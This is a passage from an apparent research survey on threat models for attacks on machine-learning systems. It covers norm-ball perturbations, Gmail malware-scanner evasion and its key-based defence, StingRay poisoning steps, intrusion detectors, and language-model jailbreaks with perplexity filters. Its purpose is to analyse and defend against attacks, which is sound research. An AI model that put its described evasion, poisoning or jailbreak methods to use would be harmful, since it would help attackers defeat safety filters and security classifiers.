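| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets past a face scanner while guards are watching |
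| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain message or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a strange border. Spammers often compose the message or image from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. In many of these cases a subtler attack would be somewhat better for the attacker, for example because it would work for longer before anyone noticed, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change can make a visible one instead.

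Gilmer and colleagues also reviewed the examples that other papers had used to justify norm balls. The most common was a stop sign altered slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. An attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing stop signs in any case, since signs sometimes blow over. Another example was a licence plate altered to confuse traffic cameras. Drivers can already buy a clear spray that is meant to overexpose photographs of the plate, which would also prevent a human reviewer from reading it.

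The simplest alternative is to look for mistakes the model already makes. If a classifier gets 5% of ordinary inputs wrong, an attacker who keeps submitting ordinary inputs needs 20 tries on average to find a mistake, and has about a 95% chance of finding one within 60. Many of the defences Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raised the ordinary error rate, which makes this attack easier.

They also tested the best defence at the time for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The defence was designed to withstand l∞ changes of up to 0.3. When the attack changed only the background and left the digit perfectly readable, the defended model got every image wrong. Drawing a random straight line across the digit also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of how it worked.

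Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this. He argues that the number of natural errors a model makes matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Small perturbations make all three easy. He thinks the right trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on attacked ones depends on how often attacks occur. A defence that adds c percentage points of error on ordinary inputs and removes g points on attacked ones lowers the overall error rate when attacks make up more than c/(c + g) of all inputs. With c = 2 and g = 40, that threshold is about 5%. For one published defence it was 7.1%, assuming that attackers stay inside the norm ball.

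#### Printed ballots

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada et al., 2026) later offered a more plausible case for invisible changes. It considers an attacker who has broken into a company that prints ballots. The attacker adds noise to the empty bubble beside candidate A's name so that a machine learning model will count the bubble as filled in. The noise has to be very faint because every voter knows what an empty bubble looks like and handles the ballot before it is counted.

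The attacker also has a budget, which is the number of ballots they can alter. Suppose 50% of voters choose candidate B, 48% choose A and 2% leave the race blank, and officials discard any vote that seems to be for both. Altering a ballot adds a vote for A if the voter left the race blank, and removes a vote from B if the voter chose B. On average, each altered ballot shifts the margin toward A by 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52 votes. With 100,000 voters, the attacker needs to alter about 3,850 ballots to tie the race, and about 4,800 for a 95% chance of winning, according to Kamal and colleagues' formula.

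This assumes that the noise always fools the model. The attack would also leave about 2,400 ballots that seem to have votes for both candidates, and anyone who checked the paper would see only one mark on each. Kamal and colleagues didn't attack any model that US elections use, so the threat is still hypothetical.

Their experiments also show how misleading a norm ball can be. They printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles. Attacks with l₂ and l∞ limits worked best on the computer, but after printing and scanning, the best attacks were those with l₁ or l₂ limits, depending on the model.

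### The case for studying norm balls anyway

One argument for norm balls is that an attacker who can make any change that leaves a cat recognisable can also make the tiny changes inside the ball, so a model that fails there fails against that attacker too. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) accordingly calls robustness in a norm ball a necessary but not sufficient condition, and defenders of norm balls mostly don't claim that real attackers stay inside them. The argument only works if the ball lies inside the set of changes a real attacker could make. It does for photographs, but changing a few arbitrary bytes often breaks a program.

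Norm balls also make progress measurable. Every image in a small enough ball has the same label as the original, so researchers can test a model on millions of altered images without having people label them. Rando and colleagues think a paper should either study a real vulnerability or advance scientific understanding, and say which. For understanding, they prefer narrow problems with exact definitions, because researchers who can't solve those are unlikely to solve vaguer ones. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, gives a less flattering reason for the popularity of norm balls: one short equation defines the problem, and researchers don't need to know anything about the application.

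A third argument is that small perturbations show how easily models can go badly wrong. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of a cat picture that a classifier labels as guacamole, though nobody will ever attack anyone this way. catherio (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, calls such examples a proof of concept. A system isn't safe if its safety depends on its classifier never making obvious mistakes.

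These are good reasons to study norm balls, but they don't show that a defence that works inside one is a security measure. Goodfellow and the other researchers who introduced the problem hoped that solving it would help with other kinds of attack. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences instead trained models directly on the norm-ball test, and the resulting robustness didn't seem to carry over to other attack models. Rando and colleagues point out that even the narrow problem is still largely unsolved after about a decade of work.

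### When a model ignores changes that matter

An image is assumed to have the same label as the image at the centre of its ball, but that label can be wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A model trained to ignore changes of that size still classifies the image as a 3. They call this an invariance adversarial example, an x′ inside the ball that people label differently from x but the model labels the same.

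They made such images from MNIST digits, some with a program and some by hand, and asked people to label them. The table shows how often people agreed that an image showed a different digit from the original.

| Largest change to any pixel (scale of 0 to 1) | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One defended model came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, it would give the original label to every image within a distance of 0.4. The model agreed with people on only 60% of the digits that a program had altered within that distance, and on 12% of those that a person had altered. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for some images that should have received a different one.

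No single radius can include every image that still shows a given digit and exclude every image that shows a different one. Let r* be the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into another digit. Some images further away than r* still show a 3, such as the same digit moved a few pixels to the left. If the defender trains with a radius below r*, the model may still misclassify the moved 3. If the radius is above r*, a model that fully meets its training objective will classify the other digit as a 3.

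A distance measure that always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes would solve this problem, but it would also let anyone classify every image perfectly by storing one example of each class and picking the nearest. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the right distance is as hard as the original classification task. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) mentions that some researchers have tried distances learned by a neural network. Gilmer and colleagues consider this circular, because the distance is supposed to measure the robustness of neural networks.

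How much this matters depends on the radius. A limit of 0.4 is almost 13 times as large as 8/255, and it's hard to turn a photograph of a cat into anything else within 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues expect photographs to show the same trade-off once someone trains models that are robust to larger changes. On MNIST, though, even models that were robust only to changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended models. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, also found that norm-ball training made classifiers more vulnerable to invariance attacks.

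Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, requires the change to be at least a certain size, rather than at most, while the model keeps its original label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attacked model stayed almost 100% confident in the original label while the pictures became coloured noise. A second network, which stood in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of them. Training on norm-ball attacks gave no protection. The evidence about actual people comes from a pilot with five participants. Random noise of the same size made the pictures even harder for the second network to recognise, so the experiment is better evidence that the attacked model needs little of the original picture to keep its label than that the attack is a particularly good way of hiding a picture from people.

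### Changing features and changing the real object

Many classifiers receive only a list of numerical features, which software extracts from an object the attacker controls, such as an email, file or network connection. A feature-space attack changes the numbers directly. In a problem-space attack, the attacker changes the object and has to accept whatever numbers the software extracts from it.

Suppose an intrusion detector, which looks for malicious traffic on a network, records how long a connection lasts and the average gap between packets. A connection of ten packets has nine gaps, so if the average gap is 0.1 seconds, the duration is 0.9 seconds. A feature-space attack might raise the duration to 1.2 seconds and lower the average gap to 0.05. Both changes are small, but no ten-packet connection could have both of those values.

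elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, list many constraints of this kind. Some features can only be 0 or 1, and others describe the replies of the target's own machines, which the attacker doesn't control. Altering a packet's header can make the receiving computer discard it, and altering its contents can remove the malicious part. Changing one thing also tends to change others, so padding a packet to raise the maximum packet length raises the average length too.

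If φ(z) stands for the features of an object z, a realistic perturbation set looks like this:

{ φ(z′) : z′ is valid and still does what the attacker wants }

Unlike a norm ball, this set leaves out every list of features that no working object could have, and it does not require z′ to be close to z. Malware authors already write viruses that encrypt their own code differently in every copy, so two copies with the same function have few bytes in common. Carlini's slides *attacks that matter* (2021) list malware as a case where norm-ball limits "don't matter".

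A norm can still be a sensible choice if the application justifies it. Gilmer and colleagues make an exception for an early spam study that limited how many features the attacker could change, because the study gave a realistic reason for the limit.

### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

The best evidence on problem-space attacks comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), which tested Gmail's system for checking attachments for malware, with Google's permission. The system works in stages because running every scanner on every file would take too much computation. A quick check looks for known malware. Then a neural network called Magika, along with some simpler tools, identifies the file type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. An attacker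 who gets a malicious PDF sent to the scanner for Windows programs doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model, and Gmail was using the same version, so the researchers could plan their attack on an exact copy. When they didn't require the file to still open, changing 5 bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time.

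To be realistic, the attack had to keep the file valid and working, so it changed only bytes that don't affect what the file does, such as comments in PDFs and JavaScript, file names inside ZIP archives and text notes in PNG images. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 such bytes near the start of the file. With this constraint, changing 13 bytes was enough for 90% success across seven common formats, and with more changes the attack always worked. The constraint therefore made the attack only slightly harder.

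These success rates are for fooling Magika. Getting malware delivered through Gmail took more work. The researchers picked a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, and made further changes to get it past the simpler file-type tools. They also removed its file extension, because Gmail uses extensions too when deciding how to treat an attachment. Gmail then delivered the file to another of their accounts. It still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu Linux, but on other systems the victim might have to add the extension back. The researchers didn't check whether malware still worked in files outside this demonstration.

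#### The remedy

Several obvious defences were weak. Retraining Magika with different random numbers and keeping the new version private cut the success rate of a 10-byte attack from 90% to 35%, but an attacker could recover most of the loss by training several models and finding changes that fooled them all. Training on attacked files helped until the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training covered 10-byte attacks, and to below 90% when it covered 15-byte attacks. Such losses would be serious for a service that scans billions of emails.

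The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes before they reach the model. It splits the input into blocks of 16 bytes and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key. Full encryption would use more rounds, but each one lowers accuracy. An attacker without the key doesn't know what input the model will receive, so an attack developed on a substitute model that the attacker trained mostly fails on the real one. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

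An attacker who obtained the key could still break the defence. More importantly, nothing limits an attacker to 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a byte count is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because malware with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware and nobody looks at the comments in a PDF. They use the count to show how fragile a model is and to compare defences. The improvement is large by that measure, but real attackers have to obey only one part of the perturbation set, the rule that the file must still work.

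### Intrusion detectors

elShehaby and Matrawy reach almost the opposite conclusion about network intrusion detectors. They argue that evading these remains impractical, because an outsider normally can't see which features the detector uses or whether it has raised an alarm. They reviewed research from 2022 onwards and picked out three attacks that came closest to being practical, each with a serious weakness:

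- Adding between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets requires no knowledge of the detector. But the attacker gets no feedback, and the padding can make the traffic easier to detect.
- Watching response times and processor load can give hints about how the detector works. But these signals also vary for unrelated reasons, and collecting them takes long enough for someone to notice.
- Training a substitute detector on intercepted traffic allows the attacker to plan ahead. But the published version assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

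They also tested whether regular retraining helps. They built three detectors, retrained them daily on a mix of old and new traffic, and attacked them with knowledge of the current model or an older one. Attacks based on the current model severely degraded the detectors. When the attacker's knowledge was one day old, all three detectors were back above 90% accuracy, even though the new training data contained no attacks. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers three days of one dataset and attacks that changed the features directly. Retraining might not affect an attacker who doesn't rely on the details of the model.

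The Gmail study is consistent with this. Magika reads raw bytes, so attackers know which features they are changing, and they could download the model. They can also email a file to themselves to see whether it arrives. An intrusion detector that used a published model and reacted visibly to each connection would probably be much easier to evade. Both cases suggest that whether evasion is practical depends more on what the attacker can find out about the system than on the requirement that the modified object still work.

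Research on intrusion detectors still uses norm balls in feature space. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 neural networks this way and found that shallow networks with fewer features were harder to fool. They call their attack model "intentionally generous" because the attacker knows everything about the detector and can edit its features, and they argue that a defence that holds up under these conditions should do even better in practice. The model is generous about the attacker's knowledge and access, but it is stricter than reality about the size of the changes. It limits how far each feature can move, while a real attacker could send twice as many packets or wait an hour between them.

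### What a change costs the attacker

Many real limits are gradual. A spammer can reword a message as much as they like, but at some point it stops selling anything. A spammer who sends a million emails and has three versions to choose from must therefore weigh how many emails each version would get past the filter against how many sales it would make once delivered.

| Version | Share delivered | Buyers per 100,000 delivered | Sales |
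|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 100 | 10 |
| Key words misspelled | 50% | 10 | 50 |
| Heavily disguised | 90% | 1 | 9 |

In this invented example, the heavily disguised version is most likely to get past the filter but sells the least. A norm ball can't represent this tradeoff, because it treats all changes up to the limit as free and all larger ones as impossible. A cost-based perturbation set assigns a cost to each change, as Blanc and Valiant's cost function does for training data, and allows any combination within the attacker's budget. The cost can be lost sales, working time, money or the risk of getting caught.

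The effort an attack takes also affects what a defence has to achieve. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that an imperfect malware classifier can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change. In their work on Gmail, Nasr and colleagues similarly aimed only to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system. Making a subtle attack on a stop sign harder achieves little if an attacker can easily knock the sign over.

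The effort an attack requires is hard to measure and can change quickly. Experts had to find the 13 bytes, but once someone has written a program to do it, the next file takes almost no effort. A limit based on the attacker's skill or time therefore needs regular revision, while the rule that a PDF has to open will apply for as long as the format exists.

### Text sent to language models

Researchers haven't agreed on an equivalent of the norm ball for language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper on why these problems are getting harder, explains why. In image classification, the correct label depends on the input. Replacing a cat with a dog isn't an attack, because the label should change, so researchers need to limit the attacker to changes that preserve the correct label. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful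 content despite its safeguards. The model shouldn't produce that content for any prompt, so the attacker's text has no original to stay close to. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker use any text.

One possible limit is fluency. Automated attacks on language models tend to produce gibberish, often as a string of odd tokens added to the end of an ordinary request. (Nasr and colleagues adapted one of these methods to choose bytes for their malware, where gibberish in a comment does no harm.) A defender can look for gibberish by measuring perplexity. If a language model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

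perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

and the perturbation set contains every text whose perplexity is below some threshold.

The perplexity threshold has to apply to short stretches of text as well as to the whole prompt. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/10 each, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The perplexity is 10 for the ordinary tokens and 10,000 for the gibberish, but only about 20 for the whole prompt. A filter that checked only the perplexity of the whole prompt would probably let it through.

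An attacker may have to write fluent text if a person will read it, as with spam, or if a filter blocks improbable prompts. An attacker typing into a chatbot without such a filter has no reason to write fluently. A strict filter would also block some legitimate prompts, since passwords, computer code and text in rare languages can look improbable.

Even if perfectly enforced, a limit on improbable text would stop the attacks that are easiest to generate by machine but miss many of the most effective ones. Rando and colleagues report that people who write jailbreaks by hand still find worse failures than automated methods do. These people write fluent prose that asks the model to play a role, builds up to a request over a long conversation, or uses persuasion that works on humans.

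It is also unclear what should count as a successful attack. A prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful passage will often produce harmful text, but the attacker already had that text. And if attackers can download the model, limits on prompts may not matter, because they can fine-tune it to remove the safeguards.

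## What the attacker knows and when it chooses

Someone who has downloaded a language model can inspect every parameter, while someone typing into a chatbot sees only its answers. Most research assumes an attacker closer to the first, following a principle from cryptography.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and people talk, so a design will probably leak eventually, and replacing a key is much easier than replacing a design.

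Machine learning researchers use the same principle to justify assuming that the attacker has full knowledge. A defence that depends on its method staying secret fails once the method leaks. The attacker in the poisoning game therefore knows the defender's algorithm.

The principle still lets the defender keep a key, but in machine learning it isn't always clear what should count as one. A good key is random, hard to guess and easy to replace. The secret number that Gmail uses to scramble a file's bytes meets all three conditions. The list of features a malware detector uses is a poor key, because an attacker can guess many of them and changing them means building a new detector. The training examples that Deng and colleagues wanted to keep secret are random, but their owner can't easily replace them after a leak.

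### White, black and grey boxes

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, usually including the model's parameters, the training data and any defence. A black-box attacker can typically only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found conflicting definitions of white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers. One paper's white-box attacker has the model but not the training data, and another paper calls nearly the same attacker grey-box. Some black-box attackers know nothing, while others can practise on models trained for the same task. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping these terms and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component of the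 system.

In *SoK*, a review of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) sort the attacker's knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training process and the defence. They conclude that knowing the model helps most, but that an attacker who doesn't know it can do almost as well by knowing the training data or the training process. Keeping a model's parameters secret is therefore weak protection if its developer trained it on a public dataset with a standard recipe.

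### Restricting one thing at a time

To measure how much each kind of knowledge matters, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, described attackers along four dimensions:

- Features: which of the model's input features the attacker knows about.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm.
- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
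- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Leverage is a limit on the attacker's actions, but it belongs in the list because knowing about a feature is of little use to an attacker who can't influence it. One label for all four is too crude. A commercial malware detector, for example, may have a public design and private training data, and it may combine features anyone can observe, such as the system calls a program makes, with secret ones, such as a reputation score.

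Suciu and colleagues tested these restrictions with StingRay, a targeted clean-label poisoning attack. Suppose an attacker has written a malicious Android app and wants a detector to let it through. The attack works like this:

1. Pick harmless apps that resemble the malicious one.
2. Add a few of the malicious app's features to each of them, such as a request to read the phone's Wi-Fi status.
3. Discard any altered app that noticeably harms the detector's performance on other apps, as measured on the attacker's own imitation of the detector.
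4. Release the rest, so that the detector's developers collect them and train on them.

The detector then learns to associate those features with harmless apps. The attacker doesn't control the labels, which come from antivirus programs, so Suciu and colleagues built thousands of altered apps and submitted them for scanning. Where the antivirus programs still labeled the original app harmless, they also labeled 89% of the altered versions harmless.

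The table shows how often the attack succeeded against a malware detector and against a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker could add up to 425 apps, about 0.5% of the training set, or 64 images. (These tests left out step 3.)

| Restriction on the attacker | Malware detector | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
| Doesn't know some features | 12% if it knows 60% of them, 3% if it knows 20% | 63% to 71% |
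| Has the wrong algorithm or settings | 33% to 35% | 65% to 67% |
| Has only part of the training set | 27% with a tenth of it | 68% with seven tenths |
| Has only similar data from elsewhere | 21% to 29% | 62% to 69% |
| Can't change some features | 32% | 70% to 78% |

Hiding features from the attacker protected the malware detector best, and it also made the attacker overestimate the attack's success. When the attacker knew a fifth of the features, the attack worked 79% of the time on the attacker's imitation of the detector but 3% of the time on the real one.

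None of the restrictions clearly protected the image classifier. Each figure comes from 100 targets, so differences of less than about ten percentage points could be due to chance. Evasion attacks were much more sensitive to restrictions. A standard attack on handwritten digits succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge, but 3% of the time when the attacker couldn't see roughly the outer third of each image.

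Leverage can matter even when the attacker knows everything. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a system that uses Twitter posts and public databases of software flaws to predict which flaws hackers will exploit. An attacker can write posts but can't edit the databases, and the attack succeeded only 6% of the time. Their attack on another system, which predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario but only 5% when the attacker could influence fewer of the features. A defender can therefore gain a lot by drawing features from sources that no single attacker controls, and this protection remains even if the list of features is published.

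The results for hidden features are less reassuring, because these attackers did not try to work out what they were missing. The researchers who attacked Gmail's file checker trained several substitute models and regained most of the effectiveness they had lost because the real model was private.

### Blind attackers

An attacker who knows almost nothing can still do provable harm. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) studies an attacker who hasn't seen the training data and doesn't know the learning algorithm. This attacker knows only what family of distributions the clean data comes from, such as bell curves of a certain width.

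In one attack, the attacker draws fake data from another member of the same family. Suppose the true distribution is either A or B, and half the data is fake. Real data from A mixed with fake data from B then looks exactly like real data from B mixed with fake data from A, so no amount of data can tell the learner which is real. If the share of fake data, η, is below a half but above a quarter, the learner can still succeed but needs more data. Its n examples are worth at most about

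n · (1 − 2η)² / η

clean ones, ignoring constant factors. With 10,000 examples of which 40% are fake, that's only 1,000, although 6,000 of them are genuine. At a quarter or less, the formula shows no harm beyond the loss of the fake examples themselves.

Few attackers control more than a quarter of a dataset. But Beatson and colleagues also considered people who protect their privacy by giving a website false information about themselves, and these people can easily supply a large share of the data about their own habits. The proof is also a worst-case result. It shows that some combination of real and fake data defeats every learner, but a blind attacker might not choose that combination. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is better evidence that little knowledge can be enough in practice, since the attacker needed to know only the victim's language.

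### What real attackers do

Many attacks in the research literature use gradients to work out how to change each number in an input so that the model's loss rises fastest. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simpler methods.

They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. The term "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" produced six.

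They then examined pages that had produced uncertain results from a security company's phishing detector, a group of image classifiers that look for things like copied logos and login forms. In July 2022, there were 9,174 such pages imitating popular sites. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of them, stopping once they had found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion. The tricks were simple, and some pages used several. The attackers had restyled the imitated company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped images on 20. The researchers found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, but they couldn't rule it out.

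This sample probably misses the most successful attacks, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Those attacks would have led the detector to classify their pages as harmless with high confidence.

Real systems are also harder to study from outside than the ones in most papers. A spammer on Facebook has to get past checks for automated behaviour, for fake or stolen accounts and for unusual activity before a classifier is applied to the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check caught them. Submitting thousands of variants to learn how the classifier works is likely to trigger the check for automated behaviour.

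The number of attempts is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The winners, two experts, needed only 320 queries but spent 42 days on them. One person did it in 12 days with 608 queries, and another team used 9,982 queries that were probably mostly automated.

In 2026 elShehaby and Matrawy, still citing Apruzzese and colleagues, wrote that no gradient attack on an intrusion detector had been confirmed. They consider blind changes to the traffic the most practical attacks.

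### What deployed systems let outsiders do

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry and asked what outsiders can access.

| Access for outsiders | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The training data | 6.6% |
| The training data and the model's inputs, as a backdoor requires | 4.7% |
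| The model itself and its inputs, as white-box evasion requires | 4.1% |
| The model's inputs, as black-box evasion requires | 34.6% |
| No data, inputs, model or outputs | 25.1% |

Research often assumes much more. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three it could alter even more. Companies in the survey typically took either none or a large share of their training data from public sources, and 10% to 30% was the least common range. Similarly, about 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries and about 16% set no limit, but only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range needed by the attacks in most of the black-box evasion papers.

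The 6.6% probably understates the opportunities for poisoning. Some companies that keep their final dataset private collected part of it from the web, where an attacker could have tampered with it beforehand. Also, 48.1% of respondents fine-tune models from other organisations, so an attacker could plant a backdoor in a model before the company downloads it.

The survey relies on what practitioners know and are willing to report. Most of them worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and Grosse and colleagues didn't recruit people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. The survey also counts every project equally, so a spam filter with a billion users would count as much as a small company's sales forecast. The figures are good evidence that full access is uncommon across projects, but they provide little evidence about the systems that attackers most want to break.

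### Managing the risk without robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies shouldn't build robust models yet. Their reasoning weighs the cost of attacks against the accuracy that robust models usually give up. Let

- A be the accuracy of the ordinary model;
- p be the share of inputs that are attacks;
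- z be the accuracy that the robust model gives up.

Suppose every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others, and all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth having only if

z < A · p

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Goodfellow described the same trade-off for norm-ball defences. This trade-off leaves out training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model.

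Raff and colleagues acknowledge that errors often don't cost the same. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, while a fraudster may have moved it out of reach. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation raises the limit from 0.95 to 8.7 points. A company that expects expensive attacks could therefore reach the opposite conclusion.

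The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that p, the share of predictions that involve attacks, is fixed. Attackers choose how often to attack, and they'd probably do it more if attacks kept working. Raff and colleagues suggest estimating p by checking random predictions. If a careful check of 3,000 predictions finds no attacks, p is probably below about 0.1%, but only for the period the check covers.

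In a 2023 preprint of the same paper, they use their own judgement to rate black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic, all white-box attacks as impractical, and black-box and grey-box poisoning as unrealistic, with a probability near zero. The poisoning rating is hard to reconcile with the false reports that spammers sent to Gmail. Their case studies also exclude attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay, although Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence suggests that many real attackers work this way.

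Their practical advice is more convincing. It includes signing each training example together with its label, requiring a credit card before someone can query a model, and retraining regularly so that attacks go out of date. They also recognise that a robust model is sometimes worth its drawbacks, as in antivirus software. Researchers took apart Cylance's antivirus product, found text it used to recognise trusted programs, and added that text to malware to get it past the product. Anyone can buy such a product and study it at home, so there are few other ways to protect it.

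### Why skilled attacks may be missing from the record

The lack of recorded gradient attacks may only mean that easier attacks still work. A phisher who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to learn about gradients. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds that attackers have other options. We can infer little from the record so far about what attackers will do if defenders block the simple tricks.

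Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave a similar explanation in a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He asked why his company should prioritise these attacks when so many attacks that are more common already get past detectors. He also said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious pattern, rather than computing the attack itself.

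An invented example shows why the cost of the tool matters. Suppose a crude trick costs $10 per attempt and works 20% of the time, or $50 per success. A skilled attack costs $1 per attempt and works 90% of the time, or about $1.11 per success, but requires a $20,000 tool. The attacker recovers that money after about 410 successes, or after about four if the tool's price falls to $200.

Automation means the later attempts take little effort. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) points out that attack algorithms run automatically, so an attacker can produce evasive inputs on a large scale. The attacker may not need gradients. In their work on Gmail, Nasr and colleagues describe a variant of their attack that tries random changes and keeps the best one.

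AI agents that can write and test software could make the tool itself cheaper, and Berlin considered the tool the expensive part. This argument is based on cost, not on an observed trend in attacks on learning systems. But the incident search dates from 2022 and the survey from 2023, so neither is good evidence about attackers who have such agents.

### Who moves last

Defenders usually have to commit first. They deploy a filter, and attackers then look for ways around it. Testing a new defence only against existing attacks reverses this order and makes the defence look better than it is.

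Suppose a defender can choose between two filters and an attacker between two attacks, with these error rates:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 5% | 40% |
| Filter 2 | 40% | 5% |

If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the matching filter and gets 5% error, but if the defender commits first, the attacker picks the attack that the filter doesn't match and causes 40%. The defender can instead choose the filter by a secret coin toss, which makes the expected error 22.5% for either attack. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle because the coin toss works like a key. But an attacker who can test inputs against the filter may soon find out which one was chosen.

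A defence therefore needs testing against defence-aware attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, Suciu and colleagues took the filter that discards harmful training messages in the SpamBayes work and used a version of it on the Android malware detector. StingRay spreads its effect over many apps, each of which does little harm alone, and the filter didn't repair any of the 97 successful attacks they tried it on. A stricter version, which was told in advance which app the detector had got wrong, repaired 15%. Koh and colleagues' five detectors also failed against defence-aware attacks.

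Suciu and colleagues suggest asking whether a defence works by hiding information or by limiting what the attacker can do. Testing it against attackers with different levels of knowledge can help answer this, because if a defence fails as soon as the attacker learns about it, most of its protection came from secrecy. Apruzzese and colleagues praise one such test of FlowLens, a system that uses network traffic to identify which websites people visit. Its developers started with attackers who didn't know it existed, then gave them more knowledge and power.

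### Attacking a model while it learns

In the attacks described so far, the attacker supplies all the poison before training starts. An online learner instead updates its model after every new example, as a spam filter might after each user report. The attacker can then react to what the model has learned and choose when to add each poisoned example.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compared a strong and a weak attacker against a learner that uses the rule

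θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − s · ∇ℓ(θₜ; xₜ, yₜ)

Here θₜ is the model at step t, s is the step size, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the new example. Both attackers know the learning rule and the filter that screens incoming examples.

| | Strong ("semi-online") | Weak ("fully online") |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The whole stream, including future examples | Only the past |
| Where it adds poison | Anywhere | At positions fixed in advance |
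| Goal | Control the final model | Cause errors throughout |

The strong attacker does best by adding its poison at the end, when no clean examples follow to undo the damage. If the filter only limits the length of an input, a simple attack can bring the model as close as the attacker likes to any chosen target. The attack is fast because each tenfold reduction in the distance to the target takes about the same number of extra points.

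The slab rule, one of the two outlier filters that Steinhardt and colleagues tested, is much stronger. In some cases it blocks every point that would push the model towards the target, so the attack would fail no matter how many points the attacker added. In experiments it often resisted attack while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. However, the defender had a considerable advantage, because it had set the rule using clean data that the attacker couldn't touch.

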